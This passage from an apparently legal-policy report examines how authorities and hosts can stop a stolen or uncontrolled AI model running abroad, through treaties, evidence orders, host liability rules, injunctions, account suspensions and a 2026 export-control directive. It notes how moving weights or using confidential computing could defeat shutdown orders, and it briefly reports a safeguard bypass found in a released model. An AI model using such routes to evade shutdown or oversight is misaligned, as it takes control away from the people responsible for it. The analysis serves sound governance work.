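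Governments are discussing an addition to the UN's cybercrime convention that may create new offences, but running an AI model that nobody can control probably won't be one of them. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals from China and Russia that mention AI. China wants to punish people who deliberately spread false information with AI, and to make some service providers liable if they should have known about a crime. Russia's much longer list includes the criminal use of AI. As the paper describes them, both proposals concern what people do with AI, and neither would make it an offence simply to run such a model. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand all want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds new crimes.

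They have good reason to be cautious. If many countries made it a crime to spread false information with AI, a government could use the same channel to pursue critics abroad, and dual criminality would no longer protect those critics. A narrow offence, such as knowingly keeping a model running after a court has ordered it stopped, would carry less of this risk.

### Political and security refusals

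Under the Budapest Convention, a state may also refuse if it considers the offence political, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. It can postpone its answer to protect its own investigation. Other treaties allow refusal if the suspect has already been tried or might face the death penalty. Free speech law can also obstruct requests to the United States. In the Europol and Eurojust survey, 6% of the judicial authorities listed it among their main problems with non-EU countries. It would probably be an obstacle in Case A if the complaint were about what a chatbot tells its users.

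The security exception is easy to abuse because the requested state decides for itself what its security requires. A government might invoke it because it wants to study a stolen frontier model, or because its own intelligence service stole the model. *Djibouti v. France* (2008) suggests how little a state can expect when its request is refused. France had refused to hand over its file on the death of a French judge in Djibouti because the file contained intelligence material. The International Court of Justice accepted that the treaty's security exception could cover the refusal. It found that France had broken the treaty by failing to give its reasons, but gave Djibouti no remedy beyond that finding.

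### Laws that forbid direct help

A prosecutor who expects a refusal might ask the host directly, but the host's own country may forbid it to answer. China's 2018 law on international criminal judicial assistance bars any organisation or person in China from giving foreign authorities evidence or other help covered by the law without official consent. China's 2021 Data Security Law also requires approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or police force. A Chinese cloud company that sent the FBI a copy of a customer's disk without approval would risk a fine in China.

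China and the United States have had an MLA agreement since 2001, so a formal request is possible. It would have to pass the political and security tests just described, and both governments treat advanced AI as a strategic asset. The Chinese rules mainly restrict handing over evidence and carrying out official measures for foreigners. A host would probably not violate them by closing a customer's account for breaking the host's terms, so a foreign developer with good evidence of theft might get further by asking the host to do that.

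Western countries have blocking laws too. A French statute of 1968 forbids people to supply commercial or technical information for foreign proceedings except through treaty channels. But the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that the statute doesn't stop American judges from ordering a French company to produce documents. The American Stored Communications Act generally prevents cloud companies from giving the contents of customers' files to foreign governments, which is the main reason the prosecutor in Paris needs the Justice Department.

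### Preservation through round-the-clock contacts

The Budapest Convention's fastest tool is a network of contact points that every party must keep staffed day and night. The prosecutor in Paris can use it to ask for the server's data to be preserved while the slower request is on its way. The American authorities can then tell the host to keep the data for at least 60 days. Preservation generally doesn't require dual criminality, which makes sense because it reveals nothing to the foreign state.

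Preserving data protects evidence, but the model can keep running. According to the treaty's commentary, preserving data doesn't necessarily mean freezing it, and legitimate users may go on using it. A host can comply by taking a snapshot of the disk, and the thief can then keep attacking hospitals from the same machine. The network is still worth using in Case B because it could secure records of where the file went. Its staff can also pass an urgent warning to the local police, who may have stronger powers.

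A newer agreement, the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, would improve this. According to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, 52 states have signed it, and its tools include direct requests to foreign companies for customers' names, faster help in emergencies and joint investigations. The president of Eurojust expected it to take effect in August 2026, but it needs five ratifications and had only four by November. *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, a page of the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists them as Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica.

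Article 10, on emergency mutual assistance, matters most for stopping a model. It covers MLA in general, not just data disclosure, so a state could use it to ask for an urgent seizure under Article 31. The emergency must involve a significant and imminent risk to somebody's life or safety, such as an attack on a hospital. The theft of a model would not qualify, even if the model were worth billions. The Protocol sets no deadline in hours for a reply, and the usual grounds for refusal still apply.

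Its direct requests for customer names would be less widely available than the number of signatures suggests. Japan has opted out of them. Hungary and Costa Rica require the foreign authority to notify local prosecutors whenever it sends an order to a company there.

### The CLOUD Act

The American CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that American investigators' warrant didn't extend to a foreign data centre. Congress settled the question while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Act requires providers under American jurisdiction to preserve or disclose data they control, wherever it is stored.

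A US court order can avoid the need for mutual legal assistance when the host is American. If a thief rents a server in Singapore from an American cloud company, a US judge can order the company to produce the disk's contents without asking anyone in Singapore. But the order doesn't require the company to switch off the machine. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) distinguishes the power to obtain data held abroad from the power to cut off a service, which rests mainly on sanctions and export controls.

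Chavez notes that a company which has neither the key nor the readable data can hand over only encrypted files. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while a computer is processing it, but a newer technique, confidential computing, is starting to hide even a running model from the host. A careful thief could therefore make a CLOUD Act order almost useless, although the host could still cut the power.

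The Act also lets the US government make agreements that exempt trusted countries from the American ban on disclosure. Agreements with Britain and Australia are in force, but France has none. British police investigating a serious crime can send an order directly to an American cloud company without going through the Justice Department, though they may not target Americans. This could cut the wait from months to days, but the police still receive only data.

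### Faster orders inside the European Union

EU countries have several channels of their own. The most common is the European Investigation Order, which 86% of the judicial authorities in the Europol and Eurojust survey used in 2024. A court or prosecutor in one member state sends it directly to a counterpart in another, who has 30 days to accept it and normally another 90 to carry it out. A quarter of the respondents complained that other states didn't always meet the deadlines. Denmark and Ireland don't take part, and Ireland's absence is awkward because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there.

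Most of the process under the e-Evidence Regulation, which started to apply on 18 August 2026, doesn't involve a second authority. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* explains that judicial authorities can send orders directly to a company's office or legal representative in another member state. The rules cover domain name services and many cloud services, but they don't bind Denmark. A company normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. The Regulation defines an emergency as an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety, including one caused by an attack on critical infrastructure.

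Eight hours is very fast for this field, but it is enough time to transfer a trillion-parameter model 36 times in succession. An e-Evidence order can only require a company to produce or preserve data. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) describes a preservation order as a freeze, meaning that nobody can delete or alter the data. The company must act on the order immediately, and it lasts at least 60 days (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The order doesn't require the company to stop the customer's program. According to Bird & Bird, the Regulation covers only data already stored when the authority makes the order, so authorities can't use it to watch where the model connects next.

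The Regulation applies to any company that offers services in the EU, even if the data is stored elsewhere. The prosecutor in Paris could try sending an order to the European representative of the company that runs the Texas server. The order would probably conflict with American law, which still forbids the company from giving the contents of a customer's disk to a foreign government. The company can raise this conflict in the French court, which decides whether to maintain the order. Customer names and connection logs are easier to obtain, since American law lets companies disclose them.

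Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported that the Netherlands and many other member states had significant gaps in implementation on the new system's first day. When Europol surveyed police between August and November 2025, only 8% said they knew the new rules very well, and 40% didn't know them at all.

An older EU regulation on freezing criminal property may be more useful for stopping the model. In an urgent case, the receiving state must decide on a freezing order within 48 hours of receiving it and carry it out within another 48. A prosecutor would argue that the server is a tool of the crime and that freezing it means disconnecting it. This argument is untested for AI models. But freezing is meant to prepare for confiscation, and a court may be unwilling to confiscate an innocent host's machine. The prosecutor could ask to freeze the model file instead,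 if the court accepts that a file is property.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

None of the channels above works reliably with China, Russia or Iran. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime might eventually, since all three have signed it, as has North Korea. It offers the same main tools as the Budapest Convention, including data preservation, searches and a round-the-clock network, and it extends cooperation on electronic evidence to any crime punishable by at least four years in prison.

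The UN Cybercrime Convention is not in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries have signed it but only three have ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications. The United States hasn't signed. According to the United Nations, the treaty takes effect on the ninetieth day after the fortieth ratification.

The first three ratifications also suggest that cooperation will be patchy. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam as having rejected the clause that would let other parties take them to the International Court of Justice. Azerbaijan will punish interference with data only if it causes serious harm, so a request for its help could fail the dual criminality test if a model has broken into systems but not yet damaged anything.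 Vietnam has declared that it will apply the treaty through its own laws, other agreements and reciprocity.

For Case C, the Convention would give a prosecutor in a signatory state somewhere to send the request, but the receiving state could still refuse it under political and security exceptions much like those in older treaties.

### Giving the case to the host state

The quickest lawful way to stop a model abroad may be for the host country's police to open their own investigation. Under Article 26 of the Budapest Convention, a state can send information to another without waiting for a request. If the server were in the United States, for example, the French police could send the FBI its address and the evidence of theft. The FBI could then open its own case and get an American warrant, perhaps on the same day. Dual criminality would no longer matter, because the Americans would be enforcing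 their own law.

Countries differ in how often they do this. In the Council of Europe's 2014 assessment, Germany reported sharing such information daily and the United States "all the time", while France, Japan and the Netherlands did so rarely or never. Local police may also have powers that no treaty offers. German police can seize an object to avert an immediate danger even if there has been no crime. This power could fill the gap in Case A or C when a model is dangerous but nobody has broken a criminal law, provided the server is in Germany and the police agree about the danger.

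A state that hands over its evidence to another state loses control of the case. The police there may prefer to watch the server for a month, or may have more urgent work.

Investigators can also ask the company to help voluntarily. Companies disclosed data in response to 76% of the requests from EU authorities that Europol and Eurojust counted for 2024, though the sample is mostly large consumer platforms such as Google and Meta. One officer described obtaining copies of whole servers this way from countries outside the EU, in a case where MLA would have been too slow to help. A host willing to copy a customer's server for a foreign police officer might also be willing to switch it off.

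## What hosts and other intermediaries must do

A host that won't shut down a customer's server voluntarily may still have a legal duty to do so. In many countries, the basic rule is that a company storing other people's files need not check them in advance and is not liable for them, but once it learns that something is illegal, it must act quickly or lose this protection. *Comparative Online Bad Guys* (Hughes, 2024) traces this rule to a 1998 US copyright statute and a 2000 EU directive. Trade agreements later helped spread it.

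Lawmakers put duties on intermediaries because intermediaries are easier to find than wrongdoers. Hughes borrows Peter Swire's comparison of large companies to elephants and small offenders to mice. Large companies, such as the cloud company in Case B, are powerful but cannot hide. Small offenders, such as the thief, reopen somewhere else as soon as a host removes them.

A host that loses its protection isn't automatically liable. The claimant still has to show that the host itself broke a law, which is often difficult.

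### Copyright notices in the United States

The fastest American procedure, under section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, does not involve a judge. A copyright owner sends the host a signed notice that identifies the work and locates the infringing copy. The owner must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and the signer must declare under penalty of perjury that they act for the owner. The host keeps its protection if it "expeditiously" removes the material or disables access to it.

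The host must then tell the customer, who can send a counter-notice. If the customer sends one, the host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has sued by then. A thief probably won't send one, because the sender has to give a name and address and accept the authority of an American court. The owner can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes the host identify the customer, and the clerk must issue it if the papers are in order.

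Section 512 is broad enough to cover a running model, because it applies to infringing material and to an infringing "activity using the material". Running a model copies the weights into the machine's memory, which American courts have treated as copying in cases about ordinary software. But Section 512 applies only to copyright, as *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) points out, and copyright may not protect weights at all. A developer would do better to base the takedown notice on stolen code that its engineers wrote, if the thief is using any. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement is liable for the damage it causes.

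Copyright holders whose work is in the training data may have a stronger copyright claim than the developer. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that the language model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data, so a weights file can arguably contain copies of books and articles. A website that stores the file may not discover this until many people are using the model. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) suggests that a site that stores users' models might find it easier to argue for section 512's protection, because it doesn't create or select the content, but warns that the protection is far from guaranteed. A model produces its answers on demand, so there is no stored copy to remove and the company running the model can only filter them.

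Hosts have had less reason to fear copyright claims since 25 March 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Court threw out the verdict because a provider is liable only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, not merely because it knew about the infringement. Justice Sotomayor warned that internet providers now have little reason to follow section 512. A cloud company that keeps the infringing file on its own disks is more exposed to liability than Cox, which only carried traffic, but it could make much the same argument.

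### Section 230 and the trade secret problem

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, gives American hosts wider protection and has no notice procedure. Nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A host can therefore often leave unlawful material online without liability, even after a complaint. The protection does not apply to federal criminal law or to "any law pertaining to intellectual property".

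A developer's trade secret claim over stolen weights probably falls outside this exception. Lawyers usually class trade secrets as intellectual property, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act states that it is not an intellectual property law for the purposes of other Acts of Congress. In *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018), a federal judge in Massachusetts found this wording decisive and dismissed a trade secret claim against the job-review site Glassdoor. Proskauer's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Claims Subject to CDA Section 230 Immunity* (2018) quotes the passage, and Wilson Sonsini's *Are Trade Secret Takedowns Real or a Myth?* predicts that other courts will follow. A trade secret claim is therefore probably weak against the thief's host, even though it is the developer's best claim against the thief.

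State trade secret law may not help either. Goldman explains in *New Paper* that the federal appeals court for the western states, including California, also applies section 230 to state intellectual property claims. Some other courts have not agreed, and Wilson Sonsini considers the question open.

A weak claim can still produce a takedown. On 1 December 2021 Snail Games told Valve, which runs the Steam game store, that a rival's game called *Myth of Empires* used stolen source code. The notice alleged both copyright infringement and trade secret misappropriation, and Valve removed the game. The makers of *Myth of Empires* sued eight days later, but in January 2022 a judge refused to make Snail withdraw the notice, partly because Snail had substantial evidence of copying. A developer that can honestly allege copyright infringement as well as theft should allege both in the same notice.

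Section 230 is poorly suited to a running model because Congress wrote it for publishing. If a model on a cloud company's machine posts insults on a website, the company can argue that its customer provided the words. If the model instead breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital would be suing the company for supplying the machine, not for publishing anything. A court might well find that section 230 doesn't apply, but the hospital would then have to prove that the company owed it a duty to prevent the attack. A developer serving its own model, as in Case A, has less protection, because the statute treats anyone partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it.

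### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers every kind of illegality, so a complainant doesn't need a copyright. Article 6 protects hosts, including cloud companies, from liability for illegal content or activity of which they have no actual knowledge, provided they act quickly once they know. Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what customers store.

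The Act defines "illegal content" as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. A weights file is information, and storing a stolen one may well break trade secret law once the host knows about the theft. A model attacking a hospital should also be covered, because the activity is illegal even if the file is not. But the Act does nothing about a model that is dangerous but breaks no law, as may be true in Case A. No court appears to have decided how the definition applies to a running model.

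Article 16 requires every host to let people report illegal content electronically. A report gives the host knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Network logs showing that a server is attacking a hospital would probably meet that test. A statistical comparison suggesting that a file was derived from stolen weights might not, because the customer could dispute it for months.

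Article 9 covers orders from courts and regulators, but the power to order a shutdown must come from some other law. The article sets out what an order must contain, such as its legal basis, its reasons and the location of the content, and limits the order's territorial reach to what is strictly necessary. The host must tell the authority without undue delay whether and when it complied. An authority in Spain can send such an order directly to a host in Ireland, though the Act doesn't guarantee that Irish courts will enforce it.

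Article 18 may be more useful in an emergency. A host must promptly tell the police if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A hospital could therefore send one report to the host and expect it to reach investigators as well.

Both the European and the American rules refer to removing material or disabling access to it, which suits a film that people download. But a host could arguably comply by blocking a model's public web address while the model keeps running and making its own connections. A notice should therefore ask the host to stop the machine and isolate it from the network.

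### Orders to companies that did nothing wrong

If the host refuses, the claimant needs a court order. Under Rule 65(d)(2), an American injunction against the thief can also bind a host that is "in active concert or participation" with the thief, but courts disagree about how much a service provider has to do to qualify. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a complaints website was not helping people who had posted defamatory statements merely by leaving the posts up. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a New York judge held that the network company Cloudflare was helping a pirate music service, because it knew of the injunction and kept serving the pirate site.

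A cloud company that keeps renting machines to a thief after seeing an injunction looks more like Cloudflare, because it continuously supplies the computing power the model needs to run. A company that only stores an unused copy of the weights could rely on *Blockowicz*.

American judges can also use the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to make their other decisions effective. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court found that the company was closely enough connected to the crime, the work was not unreasonably burdensome, and the FBI could not do it alone. Microsoft has relied on the Act in its botnet cases to get help from domain registries and hosts.

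The All Writs Act has limits. In 2016, the FBI tried to use it to make Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that it could not be forced to build a tool it did not want to exist, and the FBI dropped the request after finding another way in. Switching off a server is much less of a burden than writing new software, since cloud companies do it every day. But the Act only supports a case that a court already has power to hear, and it can't be used to override another statute. Section 230 may be such a statute. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), it prevented California courts from ordering the review site Yelp, which was not a party to the case, to remove defamatory reviews. Perez would avoid these arguments by giving authorities an emergency power to order interruptions at the infrastructure layer.

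In copyright cases, section 512 lets a judge order even a protected host to close a named customer's account or cut off access to material at a particular location. The host must normally have a chance to be heard first, which makes this slower than an ex parte order against the thief. However, a judge can order the host to preserve evidence without holding a hearing.

European courts have clearer power to order intermediaries to act. EU directives from 2001 and 2004 require member states to allow injunctions against intermediaries whose services others use to infringe intellectual property, whether or not the intermediary is at fault. Courts usually order internet providers to block a website. In the *Cartier* case, the owner of the Cartier and Montblanc brands asked the English High Court to order the five largest British internet providers to block sites selling counterfeit goods. Britain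 had a statute for blocking in copyright cases but none for trademarks. Mr Justice Arnold held in 2014 that the court's general power to grant injunctions was enough, provided that the order was effective, proportionate and not needlessly costly, and didn't obstruct lawful trade.

The providers then disputed who should pay for complying, and in 2018 the UK Supreme Court decided that the brand owner had to, because the blocking protected its business and the providers had done nothing wrong. The court left open whether a company that hosts the material should pay its own compliance costs. Even if the developer had to pay, having one server switched off would cost it very little.

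The EU's trade secrets directive has no comparable rule for intermediaries, so a developer in Germany or France would have to rely on national law or show that the host had itself become an infringer. English courts may be more helpful, because the general power used in *Cartier* isn't limited to particular rights.

By spring 2025, according to Hughes, courts in more than fifty jurisdictions had issued site-blocking orders, and many let the owner add new addresses with little further procedure when a site moves. The United States has played no part in this. Blocking a site that offers a stolen model would cut off ordinary customers in one country, but it would not stop the model from running, and people could get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from elsewhere.

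### Reaching a data centre through its parent company

An American court can order an American company to switch off a machine in a data centre the company controls in Frankfurt, even though the court can't send marshals there. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952) that a court may order anyone over whom it has jurisdiction to act, or stop acting, in another country. Cloud companies manage their machines remotely, so an engineer in Seattle can usually shut down a server in Frankfurt without help from anyone in Germany. This makes the American share of foreign data-centre investment, which Richardson and colleagues put at 48%, important for enforcement. A Chinese court could put similar pressure on Alibaba over its data centres in Singapore.

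A local subsidiary often owns the building and signs the contract with the customer. Courts generally treat it as a separate company, but they can order the parent to use whatever control it has over the subsidiary and punish the parent if it doesn't. The parent may reply that the shutdown would break German law or a contract governed by it, and the judge will then weigh Germany's interests as a matter of comity. This objection is weak when the customer is a thief but stronger in Case A, where a German business may depend on a lawful model.

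Cloud companies have begun to sell "sovereign" services in Europe, which local staff run through a local company to reduce foreign governments' power over them. If the parent company has no technical means of reaching the machines, an American court order against it may achieve little, and the claimant has to go to the local court.

### Suspension under the terms of service

The quickest route is often to persuade the host to enforce its own contract. Amazon's standard cloud agreement, for example, lets the company suspend an account immediately if the customer's use is a security risk or may be fraudulent. A thief who rents a machine in a false name to run stolen weights has probably broken several terms. Nobody has to prove who owns the weights or that the conduct is a crime in both countries, and the host's staff can act within minutes once they believe the complaint.

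In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended the social network Parler with about a day's notice because Parler had failed to remove violent posts. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. Parler found another host and returned about five weeks later. Someone with a copy of a model's weights and a new credit card would need far less time to move the model to another host.

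Hosts can cut off even powerful customers. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a Dutch data centre. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the data out of the country within days of the newspaper's first report in August. A developer should therefore ask the host to freeze the server before notifying the customer. The Digital Services Act generally requires hosts to give customers reasons for a suspension, but a host can wait to send them until the suspension takes effect.

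American hosts run little legal risk if they suspend an account in good faith, because section 230 protects voluntary restrictions on material that the host finds objectionable, and their contracts usually protect them too. But hosts decide for themselves whether to suspend an account, and policies differ even among websites that distribute models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that Hugging Face's rules prohibited models made to depict identifiable people without consent, while its rival Civitai's rules did not explicitly do so. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* lists a peer-to-peer service called Shoggoth that had no content policy and no known country, so a complainant would have had almost no one to contact.

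### Checking who the customer is

A suspension stops one account, but the thief can open another under a new name unless hosts check who their customers are. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identity rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The department's January 2024 proposal would have required these companies and their foreign resellers to collect a customer's name, address, payment details, email, telephone number and IP addresses, and to verify the customer's identity. It appears never to have become a final rule. American companies still choose to check payment details, but mainly to make sure that someone pays.

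The proposal also included a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models with possible uses in cyberattacks. That duty would not have covered a thief in Case B, who has no need to train anything. The identity checks would have been more useful, though a careful thief could evade them with a front company or someone else's passport.

Elsewhere, the rules on verifying customers' identities vary. China requires real-name registration for many online services. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive requires domain registries and registrars to collect and verify the details of people who register names, but doesn't require the same for everyone who rents a server. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to check the identities of traders who sell through them, but this doesn't cover a person renting a machine for private use.

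### The LLaMA leak

Copyright notices can do little after a leak, as Meta found in 2023. In February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown notices to Hugging Face, which was storing copies, and to GitHub, which hosted a program that helped people download the weights.

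The websites removed material, which probably made the model harder to find for a while. The notices could not remove the copies people already had, since BitTorrent has no central host that could delete them. Developers were soon running versions of LLaMA on ordinary laptops. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial uses of it, which left little reason to keep pursuing the old copies.

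Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) argues more broadly that European copyright law was built around a few large platforms and becomes harder to enforce once people run models on their own computers. That is right about small models, but the largest ones still need hardware that most people have to rent, so the hosts of those models remain worth pursuing.

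### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

Regulators moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority asked the company on 28 January what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

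The authority issued its order in two days, which is extremely fast for a public body, and it did not need to find that the model itself was dangerous. But its power covered personal data, and the model kept running in China for everyone else. DeepSeek had also published the model's weights under a permissive licence, so an Italian company could lawfully run the same model on its own machines.

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw its app in Germany. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, but Apple and Google both do. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove the app, because an Article 16 report requires the recipient to consider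 it but doesn't order removal. Removing the app would not have stopped people who had already installed it from using it.

### ClothOff

ClothOff is an app that uses AI to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued its alleged operators. According to Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*, a classmate had used the app on an Instagram picture of the girl at the beach. The complaint names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two siblings in Minsk, Belarus. It also alleges that other "nudifier" apps run on ClothOff's system, so shutting down one operator could disable several services. ClothOff says that its service can't produce sexual images of children and blocks attempts to do so.

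TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight* reports that the two main app stores had removed ClothOff and most social networks had banned it, but people could still use it on the web and through a Telegram bot. In the suit, the girl's lawyers want the owners to delete all the images and stop operating. Finding and serving the owners has been difficult, and a judgment against people in Minsk would be hard to enforce.

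San Francisco's city attorney has targeted companies that are easy to find. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the office sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudify apps in their stores. Such a letter threatens a lawsuit but, unlike an injunction, does not bind the company. It may still quickly reduce the number of people using the apps. An operator with its own website loses customers but keeps the model, as ClothOff did.

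### Hosts that ignore complaints

Everything so far assumes a host that cares about the law or its reputation. "Bulletproof" hosts advertise that they ignore complaints and accept anonymous payment. They often register in one country, keep their machines in another and rent IP addresses through a chain of small companies. Sending such a host a notice is unlikely to help and may do harm, because the host may warn the thief.

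If the machines are in a cooperative country, police can raid the building. In September 2019, after an investigation of about five years, hundreds of German officers stormed CyberBunker, a data centre that hosted drug markets and other criminal sites from a former military bunker. In 2021 a court convicted eight people of taking part in a criminal organisation. It acquitted them of helping with their customers' roughly 249,000 offences because prosecutors had not proved that they knew about the specific crimes. Because liability depends on knowledge, even a host that seeks out criminal customers can avoid liability for their crimes.

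The companies that connect a bulletproof host to the internet may be more responsive. In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian host that many spam operations used, after a journalist showed them evidence. They acted without a court order, and worldwide spam fell by about two-thirds almost overnight. A few days later, McColo got a connection through another network for several hours, and the operators of the Rustock botnet used that time to move its control servers to Russia. Anyone trying to cut off a host that holds a stolen model would have to persuade all its network suppliers to disconnect it together and keep it disconnected.

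Governments can also sanction bulletproof hosts. These hosts may also struggle to run a large model, since most rent out ordinary servers and GPUs are expensive to lose in a raid. In Case C, a single host with enough GPUs and an indifferent local government could keep a copy running after every respectable company had removed its own.

### The danger of removing too much

Stricter duties would tend to make hosts remove models first and investigate later, because a host that wrongly leaves a model running may face liability and bad publicity, while one that wrongly removes a model loses a customer at most. Competitors can exploit this. The damage may also be greater than from wrongly removing a song or video, because suspending one server could take down an AI service that thousands of businesses use.

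Section 512 addresses the objection with counter-notices and damages for false claims. These safeguards are limited, since two weeks offline could ruin a small company and a claimant who was honestly mistaken owes nothing. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to give customers reasons for their decisions, and lets users of online platforms challenge those decisions before an outside body. This outside review is available to someone who uploads a model to a public repository, but usually not to a customer renting a private server.

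Hughes answers the same objection to site-blocking by proposing strict criteria for identifying real offenders. A judge would consider the site's main purpose, whether its owners hide their identity, whether they respond to legal notices and whether they keep moving to avoid enforcement. The thief in Case B would probably meet most of these criteria, while the developer in Case A would meet few. Anonymity is the least reliable sign, because a dissident running an openly released model may have good reasons to hide. Lawful use and a prompt answer to the host's questions should count for more.

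A judge, or at least someone with enough time, has to apply the criteria, and an urgent case may not allow that. The host can instead freeze the server for a day or two, preserve the disk and ask the customer to explain. A legitimate business would reply within hours and get its service back, while a thief would probably abandon the account.

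## Orders from regulators: export controls, AI laws and sanctions

A regulator sometimes doesn't need to go to court to order a company to halt an AI model. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models from users around the world in a single evening. The government relied on export control law, because no American statute gives an agency a general power to halt an AI model.

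### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but filters passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

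Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at the company, the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. Fortune (2026) also reported the 90-minute deadline, citing a source familiar with Anthropic. The government apparently had no legal order to back the deadline, and Anthropic let it pass.

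The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., about a day after Amazon's warning.

American users lost access too, although the directive did not mention them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered a Canadian living in Seattle but not an American on holiday in Paris. A company could perhaps check passports over several months, but not for hundreds of millions of people in one evening.

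Anthropic disputed the reason for the order as well as its breadth. It said officials had described only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. The government published no technical findings, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right.

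According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, selected organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. By then, Perez reports, Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. The law firm Steptoe lists further conditions: Anthropic agreed to search for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. So an order about foreign access also gave the government a say in how Anthropic releases models to Americans.

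### Whether the directive was lawful

American export controls cover technology and software as well as physical goods. Lawfare explains that under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can require a licence immediately, without consulting the public first, by sending an individual company an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that the department has often sent these letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the June letter invoked a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

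It is doubtful whether a chatbot user receives an export, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and the user gets only answers. Commerce has advised since 2009 that renting out computing power is generally a service, which its export rules don't cover. A Harvard Law Review blog essay considers whether Commerce could have treated each answer as an export, since the user does receive it. But the letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled technology in their answers. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

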